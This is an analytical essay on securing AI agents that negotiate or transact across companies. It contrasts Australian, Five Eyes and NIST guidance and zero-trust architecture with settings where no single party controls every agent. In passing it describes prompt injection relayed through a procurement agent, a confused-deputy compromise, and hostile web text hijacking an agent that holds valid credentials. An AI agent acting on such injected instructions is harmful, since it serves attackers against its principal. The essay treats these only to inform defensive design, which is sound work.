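# AI agents that deal with each other across organisations, and the limits of security guidance written for one enterprise

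## Agents that meet across organisational boundaries

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools such as a database, a browser or a payment account, observes the result and repeats until it finishes the task. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some have begun to let them deal with suppliers, marketplaces and other firms' systems. Most security guidance for agents is written for an organisation that owns or administers everything it wants to protect. It usually recommends listing every agent, giving each one an identity, limiting what it may do, keeping logs and being ready to switch it off. A company can do all of this and still have no control over another company's agent in a negotiation, which the other company configures, runs and can change at any time. How much of the guidance still applies then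 depends first on what, if anything, the two companies have in common.

### Principals, counterparties and boundaries

Under the definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a system without a loop of planning, acting and observing is not an agent, however capable its language model. Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government. It was published on 10 August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. The report cautions that words such as "plans" and "negotiates" describe an agent's outputs, which would count as planning or negotiating in a person, and do not imply humanlike understanding or intent.

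An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The deploying organisation configures and runs the agent and answers for it. The two are often the same, as when a manufacturer runs its own purchasing agent, but they differ when a travel service runs booking agents for its clients. When a vendor hosts a company's agent, Reid and colleagues treat the company and the vendor as jointly deploying it. A counterparty agent takes part in the same interaction as another agent but acts for a different principal.

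A trust domain is the set of systems whose identities one authority issues and manages, roughly a company and everything its IT department can give an account to. A trust boundary is a line at which a system must check the other side's identities, data and instructions before accepting them as valid. The edge of a trust domain is normally a trust boundary, but trust boundaries also exist inside a company. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's email has no reason to obey it, even if the email is stored on the company's own mail server.

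Agents connect to tools and to each other through protocols, including two open ones. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the link from an agent to tools, data sources and applications. The AI company Anthropic open-sourced it in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The project's own release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises the link from one agent to another. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent publishes an "agent card" listing what it can do and how to reach it, and other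 agents read the card and delegate tasks to it without a human in between. Neither agent sees the other's internal workings, which was an explicit aim of an early Google specification. Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* assigns A2A to traffic across organisational boundaries and MCP to internal tools and data. This division is not strict in practice, because an MCP tool can sit on a server run by an unknown outside party.

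### One purchase in three settings

A company that needs server hardware might run a procurement agent with instructions about quantity, delivery date and a spending limit. A supplier runs a sales agent with a price list, current stock and a minimum price. The agents exchange offers until they agree or give up. Neither company wants the other to learn its limit, and both want any deal they make to hold. The available protections depend on the agents' surroundings, which can change even if the agents stay the same.

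When both agents belong to one firm, as when the purchasing department orders from the group's own warehouse, the same IT department issues both identities. It can read both logs, rehearse the whole negotiation in a test environment with the real agents, stop either agent and cancel the order. This is singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent in the system. Trust rests on provenance, because the firm knows where each agent came from. These controls do not make the system safe by themselves. Gradient Institute's earlier *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which dealt only with governed environments, warned that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. But if they do fail, the firm has the access and authority to repair the failure.

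A single firm may contain several organisations, as Reid and colleagues use the word "organisation" for any unit of governing authority, down to a division or even a team. A conglomerate whose divisions keep separate IT departments and profit targets may have singular governance only on its organisation chart.

The same purchase could instead take place on an online marketplace where buyer and supplier are separate companies. Both have accepted the marketplace's terms, and their agents use its message formats and identity system. The buyer can still stop its own agent, but it cannot read the supplier's logs, find out which model the sales agent runs on, or take back an order that the supplier has begun to ship. This is federated governance, in which several organisations run agents under agreed rules and shared infrastructure. A marketplace operator may set the rules, or the two companies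 may write them in a standing supply agreement. Trust is mediated, meaning that each side relies on the common framework for what it cannot check about the other. Reid and colleagues compare this to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and is still routine because both work within a shared international framework.

Such a framework has to settle what the terms in a record mean as well as how the record is formatted. In one illustration from the same study, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a well-formed order record that gives the item as coffee, the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The buyer's agent has ordered 18 bags for 7 March, while the supplier's agent has sold 18 crates for 3 July. Both readings fit the format, so neither agent has any reason to raise an alarm. Within one firm, somebody could simply decree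 what "quantity" means, but two firms have to make the meaning part of their agreement.

In the final case, the procurement agent searches the open web and finds a sales agent that nobody at the company has heard of. There is no contract yet, and no marketplace operator to complain to. The company may not know which principal the sales agent serves, whether an attacker has taken it over, or whether it is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues call this an open environment, a setting in which agents share no governing body or agreement. They advise assuming that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it looks at first, because good behaviour is easy to fake over a few exchanges.

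### The weakest common rule

These settings differ in the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. The quality of each company's internal controls does not affect which setting applies. A bank and a supplier that both have excellent controls are still in an open environment if no rule about their agents binds them both.

One company can therefore be in all three settings during a single purchase. Its procurement agent takes a request from an in-house inventory agent, asks for quotes on a marketplace and then compares them with an offer from an unknown website. Each of these links has a different floor. Because the procurement agent carries text from one link to the next, a malicious instruction on the unknown website can reach the inventory agent, even though that agent never deals with outsiders. Reid and colleagues treat risks as cumulative for a related reason: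 the problems of the in-house setting persist in the other two, which also add new ones.

Applying the criterion takes judgement. A customer who logs in and accepts a business's terms of use falls under federated governance, with the business as the mediating party. A customer who has not logged in belongs to the open environment, as does one who has logged in but "cannot be relied on to abide by terms of participation". Analysts therefore have to judge whether an agreement will hold as well as whether one exists, and two careful analysts could classify the same customer differently. In an open environment, contract and consumer law still bind the companies behind the agents, but there is no common arrangement for who issues agent identities, whose logs count, or who can stop the agents.

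Reid and colleagues also say that an organisation enters a setting through its own deployment decisions, and that it "crosses into federated or open environments by choosing to operate there". This is plausible for the procurement agent, since somebody had to give it access to the open web. But their warning about customer service describes a company crossing into such an environment without anyone at the company choosing to.

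### When the customer sends an agent

A retailer might build a support agent for refunds and order changes. Its designers expect people to use it, so they test it with people's questions. They classify it as a system under singular governance because the retailer runs every agent in it. Then a customer delegates the task to an AI browser, or to a personal agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026. The system now includes an agent that the retailer does not control and did not test against. This moves it into the federated or the open setting and exposes it to the failures typical of that setting.

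The retailer has no particular reason to notice when a customer starts using an agent, because its own software, permissions and configuration have not changed and the messages still arrive as text in the same chat window. But some of the retailer's protection came from the customer being human. A person gets tired of arguing over a refund and types slowly enough for staff to step in if the conversation becomes strange, whereas an agent can rephrase the request hundreds of times. The agent can also pass along instructions that it picked up from another website and the customer has never seen.

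It is hard to tell how often this happens. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents "are starting to appear" as users of companies' customer-facing services, but this observation doesn't include a count. They also give a reason to expect more of these agents, which is that consumers can decide to use one without asking a risk or compliance department. The same warning applies to suppliers. A company that built its procurement agent to bargain with human sales staff changes category on the day a supplier automates its sales desk, even if the supplier doesn't mention it.

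### What companies actually run

Reid and colleagues describe how companies were using agents in mid-2026, based on consultations with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial-services firms and start-ups that supply agents. The evidence base is narrow (they thank ten people for consultation on industry practice), and they call the result a snapshot. Inside companies, agents mostly did work that a person or a program could check afterwards, such as code, research and scheduling. Outward-facing agents had little freedom. They extracted structured data from submitted documents, or answered queries from a handbook and declined when it had no answer. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Companies had several agents but had not connected them, and when agents did affect each other, it was usually through a shared document, calendar or codebase, or because a coding tool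 had split a job among worker agents. Outward-facing systems with several components tended to use a router that passed the customer to a specialist, with only one agent active at a time.

In their negotiation examples, the agents deal mostly with people in the other organisation, not with other agents. Pactum's agents bargain with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within set parameters. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, and the carriers are still largely human.

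Agents already commit money across organisational boundaries in production. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of certain cards authorise an agent to complete purchases, and Visa and Stripe launched comparable infrastructure around the same time. However, these schemes are weak evidence about how often two agents deal with each other, because a shop does not need its own agent to accept such a payment. The buyer's agent can use an ordinary checkout page.

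Counting is difficult for other reasons too. Large retailers run automated pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day, so one company's software continually affects another's without either sending a message. Together, these systems fit a broad definition of a multi-agent system spanning several companies, though they may not include a language model. Raw numbers of agents, by contrast, can overstate how many people are behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

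Accounts published since the Australian study show more traffic between companies' agents, most clearly where the companies' interests align. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps on its platform. Celia can hand a long-running task to an app's agent or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect with Huawei's and other phone makers' assistants in this way, so users can start a message or call through them. The foundation hosts the A2A protocol and gives no usage figures. The agents work in a federated arrangement and do not bargain with each other, but they are exchanging work between companies in production, which is more than the consultations had found.

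The reports of negotiation mostly describe the buyer's side. Vertice (2026), which sells procurement software, launched a negotiating agent called Ana in September and claims, in its own press release, more than 4,000 live software negotiations with average savings of 18 per cent. According to the release, Ana also drafts messages in the customer's own voice, which it learns from earlier emails. This matters more for security than the savings do, because a supplier that receives such a message may have no easy way to tell that no person wrote it, the same problem the retailer has at its refund desk.

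Vladimir Keil, who heads Lio, another company that sells procurement agents, was more guarded in an investor's podcast in October. According to 鲍's account in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, he said that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first a person approves every round, and customers later raise the agent's limit from thousands of dollars to tens or hundreds of thousands. Keil also argued that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on purchases below $50,000, because large companies had never bothered to negotiate those. That is true if the worst outcome is a missed discount, but not if the agent reveals its spending limit to every supplier it meets or accepts terms nobody has read.

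In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents bargained for both buyers and sellers. Each of 69 employees received an agent that had information on what its owner wanted to sell and buy. The agents advertised and exchanged offers and counter-offers in Slack channels without human intervention. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas* (2026) reports that they closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. Buyers and sellers had opposed interests and real goods at stake, but one company had set up every agent and the channels they used, so this was singular governance in the terms above. The project does not show how the same agents would perform without a common administrator.

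Reports of agents dealing with each other across organisations describe prototypes and predictions. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the technology-services company Cognizant, says systems in which agents complete transactions are "not practical yet" because people do not trust agents with binding prices. A follow-up, *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), describes a demonstration in which a traveller's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent, and ordinary code rather than a language model handles the binding price. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) says buyer and supplier agents "may eventually" settle payment terms with each other.

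Reid and colleagues nevertheless regard two-sided negotiation as a near-term extension of systems like Walmart's. The two companies would not need to plan it together, because if the buyer already uses a negotiating agent, the supplier only has to install one too.

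## What current guidance assumes about who controls the system

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends more than a hundred practices. A company can adopt many of them for its procurement agent, whoever that agent negotiates with. For example, it can give the agent few permissions and have a person approve large payments. Other practices work only if the company also has some power over the supplier's agent.

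An enterprise-centric assumption is that one party holds a particular power over all the agents in an interaction. A control depends on such an assumption if it stops working, or works only in part, once another organisation runs one of the agents. For example, a plan to reconstruct a failed deal from both agents' logs depends on one party having access to both logs. A spending limit on the buyer's agent does not depend on an enterprise-centric assumption, because the buyer's payment system enforces the limit no matter what the supplier's agent writes.

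The agencies' recommendations depend on seven of these premises. They assume that one party keeps a single inventory of all the agents, issues their identities, sets their policy, holds their records, can test them together, can stop them and reverse what they did, and has given them a common purpose.

### Seven powers and the controls that need them

The agencies advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, refuse any agent or key that is missing from it, and periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. A buyer can enter a supplier's agent in its own registry and refuse all others. The periodic comparison is harder because it needs a shared inventory, which requires the buyer to see into the supplier's systems. The supplier can replace the model behind its agent, or split the work among several sub-agents, without any change to the buyer's registry entry.

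Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity, tied to an authorised role. Inside a company, one department issues the identity and decides the role. Between companies, a certificate can show which key the sales agent holds, but the role attached to it is the supplier's own claim. The agencies accept alternatives to a managed identity service, including decentralised identifiers, which need no central issuer, and public key infrastructure, in which certificate authorities vouch for keys. They are stricter about attestation, where an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code, but a buyer has no particular code to expect from a supplier's agent.

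A policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow a request, is central to the zero-trust designs in SP 800-207, published by NIST, the US standards institute. The agencies want a centralised one to check every request at runtime. A buyer can do this for requests to its own systems. But the supplier's policy, if it has one, determines whether the sales agent may pass the buyer's delivery schedule to a third company.

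The agencies recommend unified audit logs of everything that passes between agents. They also want organisations to monitor internal processes, including an agent's reasoning, as well as inputs and outputs. In the server purchase described earlier, neither company would want to share such records, because each agent's reasoning is likely to include its company's price limit.

The agencies also recommend testing the whole system, since analysing one component at a time can miss risks that come from interactions. Their suggested tests include running agents in a sandbox, attacking several agents at once, and varying whether other agents are present. A buyer can usefully test its agent against a simulated supplier's agent in a sandbox, but the simulation will be the buyer's guess at the real one, and the supplier may install a new version the next day.

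When something goes wrong, the agencies expect people to be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions afterwards. They also recommend automatic limits on an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour, and a way to restore an earlier version that worked. The buyer can apply these controls to its own agent, but it cannot recall a message that the supplier has read, and restoring an earlier version of the procurement agent does not cancel an order it has already placed.

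Common purpose is the easiest of the seven assumptions to overlook. The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. They also suggest redundant agents that check each other's outputs. Agreement among agents is evidence only if they are all trying to get the same thing right, so a sales agent's confirmation that a price is fair is weak evidence for the buyer. The same problem affects their advice to catch "goal drift" by comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline. A sales agent that pushes for a higher price hasn't drifted, because it is doing what the seller intended.

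All of this depends on reading "all agents" literally. A more charitable reading is that the phrase means all the agents in the organisation's own system. Most of the seven problems would then disappear, because the guidance would not cover the supplier's agent. The right reading depends on what the agencies meant to cover.

### A procurement agent whose vendors do nothing

The agencies address organisations that "design, develop, deploy and operate" agentic systems. They cover risks from system components, integrations and downstream use, and do not exclude other organisations' agents. Each main group of recommendations has a note listing its audience, which is some mix of developers, vendors and operators. These notes do not include organisations that have to deal with another organisation's agent.

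The agencies' example of excessive privilege is a procurement agent. An organisation lets the agent manage approvals and communications with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs show a trusted agent doing permitted things, so the organisation is slow to notice. The agencies call this a confused deputy, meaning that an attacker gets a trusted agent to do what the attacker could not do directly.

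The agent in this story communicates with vendors, but no vendor takes any action. The attacker enters through a tool, the organisation's own agents spread the damage, and the organisation can apply the lessons (narrower privileges, less implicit trust, stronger identity controls) on its own. The example serves its purpose, but it is less useful against a vendor whose own agent slips a new clause into the fortieth message of a negotiation, because that agent has compromised nothing and holds no stolen credentials.

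Elsewhere, the agencies treat other people's agents as a kind of third-party component. They warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a name close to a legitimate one. They advise organisations to verify that components are up to date and come from trusted sources, keep a registry of them, and restrict tools to approved versions. When buying an agentic system, organisations should also consult official guidance on software bills of materials, which list the parts of a program. This is sound advice for something a company buys and installs, but nobody on the buyer's side installs a counterparty agent. The buyer has no version to approve, and the supplier has little reason to hand over a list of parts. In an appendix, the agencies also tell organisations to incorporate only components that "the owner fully understands", but almost no company could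 deal with a counterparty agent if that rule covered them.

The agencies could fairly answer that a company which followed their advice would avoid the worst of this. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. An agent under those rules would not sign a supply contract alone. The rules help less with an agent that reveals its spending limit, because it can do so in an ordinary message, long before there is an action to approve. They also help less with the retailer's refund desk, where the company may have judged the task low-risk with human customers in mind.

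Some of the agencies' controls also work against outsiders, although the agencies give no advice for that case. A company can filter incoming text for prompt injection, check that messages are fresh and unaltered, and lower its trust in an agent that behaves oddly, all without owning the other agent. The agencies say that existing threat lists, including one from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), concentrate on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. They also ask organisations to share threat information across industries, but they say much less about dealing with an organisation whose interests conflict with the defender's.

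### Why NIST began inside the enterprise

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It would run at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes how it did so. The project would focus on enterprise uses because these allow "greater control and visibility" over agents and the systems they access. The initial effort would explicitly leave out identifying and managing "external agents from untrusted sources", though later iterations could take up public-facing or individual agents.

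The three suggested uses are helping staff with everyday work such as calendars and policy documents, analysing security information, and developing and deploying software. None requires an agent that acts for a different principal.

There are good reasons to start with a single enterprise. The centre's final product is a practice guide with working examples, and a laboratory can build one company's registry, access rules and logs and test whether they work. An arrangement between organisations with no existing relationship is much harder to demonstrate when vendors and standards bodies have not settled what it should be. Even the enterprise work began earlier in the development of standards than is usual for the centre. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a conference that standards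 are normally "in a much more mature place" when the centre begins such a project.

Companies also make basic security mistakes internally. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described people giving agents their own passwords, developers leaving long-lived access keys in configuration files, and users clicking "allow" by reflex because an agent asks too often. Fixing these mistakes would also help secure dealings between organisations. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the other company cannot tell the agent from the employee, so the agent needs a distinct identity before the company can check whom it represents.

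The same post says consumer uses are harder because an enterprise has "little to no control over the agentic identity" and may struggle to tell an agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user's identity, but NIST described that work as in its early phases. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies were giving outward-facing agents very little freedom.

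Guidance written for one enterprise may still be useful when its agents deal with other organisations. Booth and colleagues' list of candidate standards includes OAuth, which lets a program get limited access without its user's password, and the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which can create, update and revoke identities across systems. Companies already use standards like these when employees sign in to an outside service with a work account.

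However, a project that selects cases for control and visibility is selecting those in which the seven premises are most likely to hold, so successful demonstrations will reveal little about which controls fail without them. Some design decisions will also be hard to undo. For example, a registry that requires every agent to have a responsible employee has no obvious place for a supplier's agent. The order of work also assumes that a company can decide when outsiders' agents arrive, which the retailer with the refund desk could not.

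NIST received versions of this objection. Persona (2026), which sells identity verification and would gain from wider demand for it, asked NIST to address consumer uses alongside the enterprise focus or shortly after it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains identity standards, responded to a separate NIST request for information on agent security. It argued that many of the risks for agents working across several parties and domains are "failures of trust governance", such as improvised allow lists and weak ways to revoke access, rather than faults in token formats or encryption. If the foundation is right, a company could implement every token standard correctly and still have no agreement with its supplier about whose decision to revoke access is binding.

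### What NIST decided after the comments

The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. The centre then decided early on to look at consumer-facing uses as well as enterprise ones.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten design principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they cover both kinds of use and will guide demonstrations in both settings before the centre publishes its practice guide. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

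The project has since changed its name. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use. The centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback with no fixed deadline. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a talk scheduled for 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) promised an account of what NIST had learned from the comments and how they had shaped the planned project. The entry contained no further decision about external agents.

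The October decision therefore reverses part of the February exclusion. A shopper's agent on a retailer's website is a counterparty agent, and NIST now intends to demonstrate something for consumer settings. It is less certain that the decision covers a supplier's sales agent, which is neither a consumer's agent nor an enterprise agent under the buyer's control.

As Biometric Update summarises them, under the principles organisations should give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes rise. What an agent is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be kept in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. An organisation can apply most of this to its own agents, and a company that owns a database can insist on much of it for any agent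 that wants access. Tracing and recording require more when the agents belong to different companies. To trace a stranger's agent to its launcher, a company needs someone it trusts to vouch for the link. The agent's owner may also be able to alter a record that the agent cannot, which matters far more in a dispute between two companies than it does inside one.

### The premises in three documents

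The table compares the six agencies' guidance with NIST's concept paper of February and its post of August. "Relied on" means that the document recommends or favours something that would require the power in question if applied to every agent in an interaction. "Relaxed" means that the document offers a way to proceed without that power or recognises that the power is missing. "Not addressed" means that it does neither.

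| What one party has for all the agents | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Booth and colleagues | NIST, August post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inventory | Relied on: "reconcile the registry against the live set of agents" | Relied on: uses chosen for "greater control and visibility" | Relied on for enterprises: favours a central repository of agent identities |
| Identity issuer | Partly relaxed: accepts decentralised identifiers | Partly relaxed: asks whether to tie identities to organisational boundaries | Relaxed for consumers: "little to no control over the agentic identity" |
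| Policy | Relied on: "centralised policy decision point for each request" | Relied on: considers a standard that puts policies in "a unified graph" | Not addressed |
| Set of records | Relied on: "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions" | Relied on: visibility "within a given system, platform, or network" | Not addressed |
| Ability to test the whole | Relied on: "multi-agent red teaming" | Not addressed | Not addressed |
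| Ability to stop and reverse | Relied on: "auditing and reversibility following task execution" | Partly relaxed: revocation across systems, nothing on reversal | Partly relaxed: credentials that expire quickly |
| Common purpose | Relied on: "multi agent approval for moderate stakes actions" | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The agencies' column shows the most reliance on these assumptions, partly because their guidance is by far the broadest. NIST's two texts concern identity and access, so it would be unfair to fault them for omitting joint testing. Identity is also the assumption that all three documents loosen to some degree, which fits the long history of signing in across organisations. None of them loosens the assumption of common purpose, and login standards cannot help with this because a correctly identified sales agent still works for the seller.

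### Silence, stated limits and misleading advice

In a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that NIST's AI safety playbook "leaves victims dangerously exposed". Advice for those who build and run agents may indeed do little for a company harmed by someone else's agent. But calling this a blind spot in the guidance implies that its writers overlooked the problem, and the documents differ on whether they did.

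Booth and colleagues identified the problem of dealing with other organisations' agents in their concept paper, but postponed work on it. The paper states this limit, so readers know to look elsewhere for guidance on those agents. One can disagree with the priorities, but a declared limit of scope is not an error, and NIST has since changed that scope.

NIST has also written guidance that covers two organisations. In September 2026, it and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency finalised NIST IR 8587, on protecting the tokens that programs present to gain access. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) says the guidance divides the work between a cloud provider and its customer. The provider protects signing keys and issues tokens securely, while the customer configures the service and reviews permissions. They have to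 coordinate when they revoke access, share security signals or investigate an incident. As an example of the threat, NIST cites an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

The division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer is a useful precedent for cases where no single owner can perform them all. But the provider and customer have a contract, and both lose if an attacker forges a token. When agents act for a buyer and a seller, the two may have no contract yet, and one may gain from the other's mistake.

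The six agencies' guidance covers integrations and mentions other agents as components, but gives no advice on an agent that bargains for someone else. It is unclear whether the agencies thought the ordinary controls were sufficient for this case or didn't consider it. In one respect this is worse than a stated exclusion, because a company may finish the document believing that its procurement agent is covered. Adding a sentence on scope would fix the problem.

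Misleading advice is more serious, because a careful reader who follows it may end up worse off. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where an error would do serious harm. Suppose a company does this while its agent orders only from its corporate group's warehouse. Orders count as reversible, so the agent may place them without approval. If the company later connects the agent to outside suppliers and keeps the classification, the agent will still place orders without approval, even though the company can no longer assume they are reversible.

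Approval by several agents can fail in a similar way. A workflow that counts confirmations without checking whom each agent works for might accept the supplier's agent as the second approver of a price. The agencies don't recommend such a workflow, and a competent designer would probably notice the problem in a simple purchase. It would be easier to miss on a marketplace where dozens of agents check each other's data.

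The agencies recommend mutual transport layer security (mutual TLS), in which both ends of a connection present certificates, for all calls between agents. They say this is "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a party cannot later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS does establish who is at each end, but the two sides then protect their messages with keys that both of them know, so either could have fabricated a saved transcript. This hardly matters within one company, which can rely on its own logs. But if a supplier denies having offered a price, a transcript that the buyer could have fabricated is weak evidence. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands and instructions. If the buyer asked the supplier's agent to sign its offers in the same way, it could show the signed offers to an arbitrator.

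## Zero trust without a single policy owner

Companies used to protect their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept strangers out, but an attacker who got past it could move easily from one system to the next. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for a resource and does not grant access on the basis of network location. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out NIST's version in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). They tell a company to assume that an attacker is already on its network, and to treat its own systems as no more trustworthy than anyone else's. A company that works this way seems well prepared for another company's agent, which it has no reason to trust either.

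The design has seven tenets. A company should treat every data source and computing service as a resource, and secure all communication wherever it comes from. It should grant access one session at a time, with the fewest privileges the task needs, and access to one resource should not give access to another. Policy should be dynamic, so that each decision takes account of the requester's identity, software, recent behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day. The company should monitor the condition of all devices and software it owns or is associated with. It should authenticate and authorise strictly before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating during the session. It should also collect as much information as it can and use it to improve its policies. Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that a particular implementation may not fully meet.

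### One request inside a firm, and one between two

Suppose the procurement agent needs last year's server spending from its company's finance database. A policy enforcement point sits in front of the database and passes the request to the policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that carries it out. The engine checks the agent's identity and privileges, the condition of the machine it runs on, the database's access requirements and current threat reports. It may also compare the request with the agent's usual requests. If the engine approves, the administrator issues a credential for this session and tells the enforcement point to open a connection. The enforcement point closes the connection when the work is done or when the administrator reports a problem. If the agent then requests payroll records, the engine must make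 a new decision.

The same agent now needs to check the supplier's stock and place an order. Rose and colleagues describe the pair of decision and enforcement points for one enterprise, and the natural extension is to give each company its own. The buyer's pair decides whether the agent may contact this supplier and order this much, and the supplier's pair decides whether the agent may see stock levels. The buyer's engine has detailed information about the procurement agent but almost none about the stock system. The supplier's engine has information about the stock system but must rely on the buyer for most facts about the agent. Both may approve, but no component in either company is responsible for checking the combined effect of the two decisions.

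### Partners in, the public out

The six agencies' guidance left its scope unclear, but Rose and colleagues say their tenets apply to an organisation's internal work and its joint work with partners, not to services for consumers or the anonymous public. They explain that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, although it may be able to apply some to registered customers. The tenets therefore cover an established supplier but not a sales agent that the buyer finds on the open web. They partly cover the retailer's refund desk if the customer logs in.

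In one scenario, a company gives visitors and maintenance contractors internet access but hides its own resources from their devices. In another, Enterprise A runs a database for a joint project and lets in certain employees of Enterprise B. Enterprise A can create special accounts for them, which soon become hard to manage, or both enterprises can join a federated identity system that lets each recognise the other's staff. For a public web page with no login, the tenets "do not directly apply". A company can set password rules for registered customers and offer them a second login factor, but it can't demand much more.

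The collaboration scenario is the closest to a purchase, but only Enterprise A's resource is at stake in it, and both enterprises want the project to succeed. In a purchase, each side owns something the other wants, and the agents exchange messages as well as request access. If the buyer's agent reveals a spending limit in a message, there is no access request to check, so the buyer will miss the leak unless it also inspects what its agent sends.

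The advice in the public scenario is more dated. Rose and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in requests from unknown types of browser could indicate an automated attack, and that the company could limit requests from those clients. This was sensible in 2020, but a retailer that follows it now might block paying customers who have sent an AI browser to shop for them.

### The case for carrying it over

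There is a good argument that zero trust needs little change to work between companies. Zero trust never relied on trusting the requester, so an unknown company's agent is just another requester. Even when nobody owns the whole system, every resource has an owner. For example, the supplier owns its stock records and the buyer owns its bank account. If each owner checks requests for its own resources, every resource is protected and the companies don't need a common policy.

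Much of this is right. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, where the receiving agent enforces its own policy before it accepts a task and again before it uses a tool. Reid and colleagues also advise against treating any counterparty's request as inherently trustworthy, and they list this among the controls a deploying organisation can apply on its own. A supplier that follows this advice can keep strangers out of its stock records no matter how badly the buyer runs its agents.

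However, the check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. Rose and colleagues expect an outside service to control only one input to an access decision, threat intelligence. The company's own systems supply the rest. Zero trust therefore still requires a company to trust the systems that supply these facts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly points out that central policy engines can rely on a common understanding of identities, roles and labels inside an enterprise but not across organisations.

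Most of what the supplier learns about the procurement agent, such as its role, model and instructions, is the buyer's claim. The supplier must still decide whom to trust about the agent's identity. Rose and colleagues offer two ways to learn more about a partner's device. The partner can install monitoring software on it, or connect through a web portal without installing anything. The portal is more realistic here, because few buyers would allow a supplier's monitoring software next to their procurement agent. But the supplier can examine a device through a portal only when it connects, and may learn little about it even then.

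A full inspection of the machine would still not show what an agent has been reading. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on high-performance computers, says that knowing who is asking and in what context is necessary but insufficient. Hostile text can hijack an agent with valid credentials and divert it from its task. The agent may have read that text on a website ten minutes before it contacted the supplier.

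*Agent-ZTA* (2026) deals with a similar problem in chains of delegation. If an attacker compromises an agent after it has passed work to others, those agents may still hold valid credentials. The paper proposes a model that sends changes in security state along the chain, limits each agent's effective permissions and makes policy decisions outside the language model. A security team can connect these signals within one company, but between companies the compromised agent's owner would have to tell the others promptly about the breach, and it might prefer to investigate first.

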